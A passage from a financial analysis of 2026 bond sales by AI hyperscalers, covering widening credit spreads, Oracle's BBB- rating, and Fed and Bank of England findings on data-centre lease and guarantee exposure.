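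Those moves cost holders of a ten-year note about half a percent at most. But UBS wrote on 27 July that spreads on several long technology bonds had widened by 20 to 50 basis points since their sale. For a 30-year bond with a duration of about 14, that is a loss of roughly 3% to 7%.

Bonds maturing in more than ten years made up 32% of technology companies' bond sales in 2026, compared with an average of 19% since 2024. When spreads change, the value of a billion dollars of 30-year bonds changes about three times as much as that of a billion dollars of five-year bonds, so the total amount sold understates how much risk investors had to take on.

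Supply was only one cause of the sell-off. Alphabet's larger spending plan also helped trigger it, according to Dina. UBS thought investors had begun to doubt how soon the companies would earn a return, and pointed to customers moving to cheaper AI models and to rising prices for memory chips. By then the price of default insurance had reached records for Alphabet and several other AI companies. Fear of default may not be the only reason, because banks that have lent heavily to an industry often buy insurance to reduce their own exposure, which pushes up its price.

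The banks that sell bonds changed their methods over the summer. Bloomberg reported that they sounded out investors earlier and stopped including the largest technology sales in their weekly forecasts to avoid alarming the market. For BlackRock's Meta project, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley gave more of the bonds to pension funds and insurers and fewer to investors who trade quickly. The spread soon narrowed, but BlackRock had to offer a larger concession to attract the pension funds and insurers.

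John Servidea, who helps run investment-grade lending at JPMorgan, thought the market would eventually absorb the AI companies' debt but that its size and speed had caused "indigestion". JPMorgan earns fees from these sales, which gives him a reason to sound optimistic, so his comment about indigestion is more convincing than his prediction that the market will absorb the debt.

### The price of being an AI borrower

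By September, bonds from AI-related companies had an average spread of about 115 basis points, according to Goldman Sachs data in KSL's report, compared with 78 for all investment-grade bonds. Some of that 37-point gap may be because the AI companies have sold so many long bonds. A fair comparison would match each bond with one of the same rating and maturity.

Lon Erickson of Thornburg Investment Management said Meta and Alphabet had consistently paid more to borrow than similarly rated companies. Russell Brownback of BlackRock said some borrowers with double-A ratings were paying almost as much as companies rated triple-B, two letter grades lower. Disney's spread in February was slightly smaller than Alphabet's, which suggests that Alphabet was already paying a little extra then.

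Fund managers told Reuters that they disliked the amount of hyperscaler debt and the difficulty of predicting how much more would follow, though they weren't worried about defaults. Several preferred to buy bonds from other industries. The insurance broker Aon drew $65 billion of orders for $13.5 billion of bonds in September, and the spread on its 30-year bond fell by 35 basis points during the sale.

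That is $4.80 of orders for each dollar of bonds sold, hardly more than Alphabet's $4.60 in August. The better evidence is Moran's remark that recent bond sales to finance takeovers in the drug and insurance industries had needed little or no concession, while Alphabet had to offer a large one.

The gap costs the borrowers little. Goldman expects hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027, about 60% more than it estimated for 2026. Paying an extra 37 basis points on those bonds would cost them about $1.6 billion a year, while UBS expects them to spend more than $1 trillion on their businesses in 2027. Spreads would have to rise several times further to slow the borrowing, and investors' limits or the companies' wish to protect their ratings may stop it sooner.

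### Oracle and the edge of investment grade

Ratings matter most for Oracle. By late July, S&P had cut its rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. UBS put Oracle's debt at more than four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The bank expected Oracle to sell no more bonds in 2026, though it might still raise money through other companies' balance sheets.

Another cut to Oracle's credit rating would have a much larger effect than the last, because funds that limit their holdings below investment grade might have to sell its debt. The funds that specialise in riskier bonds would have to absorb it, and they manage much less money.

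Meta is much further than Oracle from a junk rating, even after S&P gave Meta a negative outlook in October. The risk for Alphabet's lenders is indirect. If Oracle's bonds fell sharply, funds that lost money on them might lend less to the whole industry.

### What the central banks found

The Fed's concern grew during 2026. In February its staff worried more about high share prices than about technology companies' debt (Ma, 2026, *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*). In November it added a section on borrowing for data centres to its twice-yearly financial stability report.

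That section counts more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It also counts more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, which require a customer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the seven companies' ordinary debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

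The $3 trillion is a maximum because a dollar of rent due in 20 years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease at $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, but at a 6% interest rate those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings. Most of it was their own leases and orders, and only about 4% was guarantees for other companies. Alphabet's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to $896 billion in June, which would be more than a quarter of the total if the Fed counted them all. Leases and orders are still a burden, but a company that rents a data centre gets to use it. Guarantees are more worrying for lenders because a company has to pay when someone else fails. The Fed's data end in June, and Alphabet's guarantees nearly doubled over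 the following three months.

The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, EconoTimes reports. The gap between this and the Fed's $3 trillion estimate is less alarming than it looks, because the Bank's figure includes ordinary debt. Adding the Fed's $800 billion for such debt brings its total to $3.8 trillion.

Both central banks worry about who would lose money if demand for AI fell short. Developers use a hyperscaler's lease to borrow for construction, and life insurers, high-yield funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of that debt. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, developers and related borrowers, including utilities and private credit funds. Barr warned that investors may sell more in a panic when "it is hard to know where risk resides".

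The Fed also asked 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms about the main risks to the financial system. Of these, 87% named AI, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers also covered share prices and cyberattacks that use AI, so the rise is only partly about debt.

樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告* that the Fed compared the data-centre boom with the building of telecoms networks in the late 1990s, and thought investment might soon grow faster than it did then. But the Fed also noted that, until 2026, the hyperscalers' strong cash flow had let them invest on this scale with less debt. That protection is weakening. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, Moltzen reports. Kitson wrote that Microsoft was the only large technology company still generating spare cash that quarter.

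### The case for calm

The hyperscalers' earnings have grown almost as much as their debt. Brill calculates that they added $365 billion of debt between the end of 2024 and late 2026, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) rose by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings, far below Oracle's ratio of more than four.

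But EBITDA makes companies that buy a lot of equipment look more profitable than they are, because it excludes the cost of the equipment wearing out. If a company spends $6 billion on servers that last six years and earn $1.5 billion a year before depreciation, its EBITDA rises by $1.5 billion a year, but it needs $1 billion of that to replace the servers. Free cash flow is a stricter test, and Brill expects the group's free cash flow to reach about minus $200 billion in 2027 before turning positive by 2029.

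He also points out that the borrowing has hardly affected the rest of the market. Investment-grade spreads were still below 80 basis points in late November, and yields were higher than they had been for most of the past decade, which attracts buyers who care about total income. The Fed also found that investment-grade spreads had changed little and were below their long-run median, and that business debt was slowly shrinking relative to the economy.

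The average spread can hide a good deal of strain. If AI companies make up a tenth of an index and their spreads widen by 30 basis points, the average rises by only 3. It may not rise at all if investors who avoid AI bonds buy other companies' bonds instead, as Moran described.

Investors kept lending even in the worst weeks. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 19% in October and technology bonds fell too, yet the $50 billion week began before the month was over. On this evidence, the market can absorb the debt at little extra cost to the borrowers, but existing lenders lose money as bond prices fall. Brill seems to agree about the effect on prices, since Invesco was holding back cash to invest "as the market continues to cheapen".

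### What would settle it

Goldman forecasts that hyperscalers will sell $420 billion of bonds in 2027. If that is roughly right, the year will test how much the market can absorb. The most useful measure would be the gap in yield between AI companies' bonds and others of the same rating and maturity. If hyperscalers sell that much and the gap stays below about 40 basis points, investors' limits were less of an obstacle than they seemed in 2026. If the gap doubles while earnings hold up and ratings stay the same, the market is running out of willing lenders.

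Spreads in the days after each sale would be an earlier sign. If they narrow on about two-thirds of the hyperscalers' new bonds, the normal share for other companies, the market is no longer struggling to absorb the debt. A rise in spreads for companies like Aon would be a worse sign, because it would mean that AI borrowing had begun to make credit more expensive for everyone else.

Neither measure would show who holds the riskier debt behind the data centres. The Bank of England may provide some information on that in the second quarter of 2027, when it plans to publish the full results of an exercise on how private lending markets would cope with a shock.
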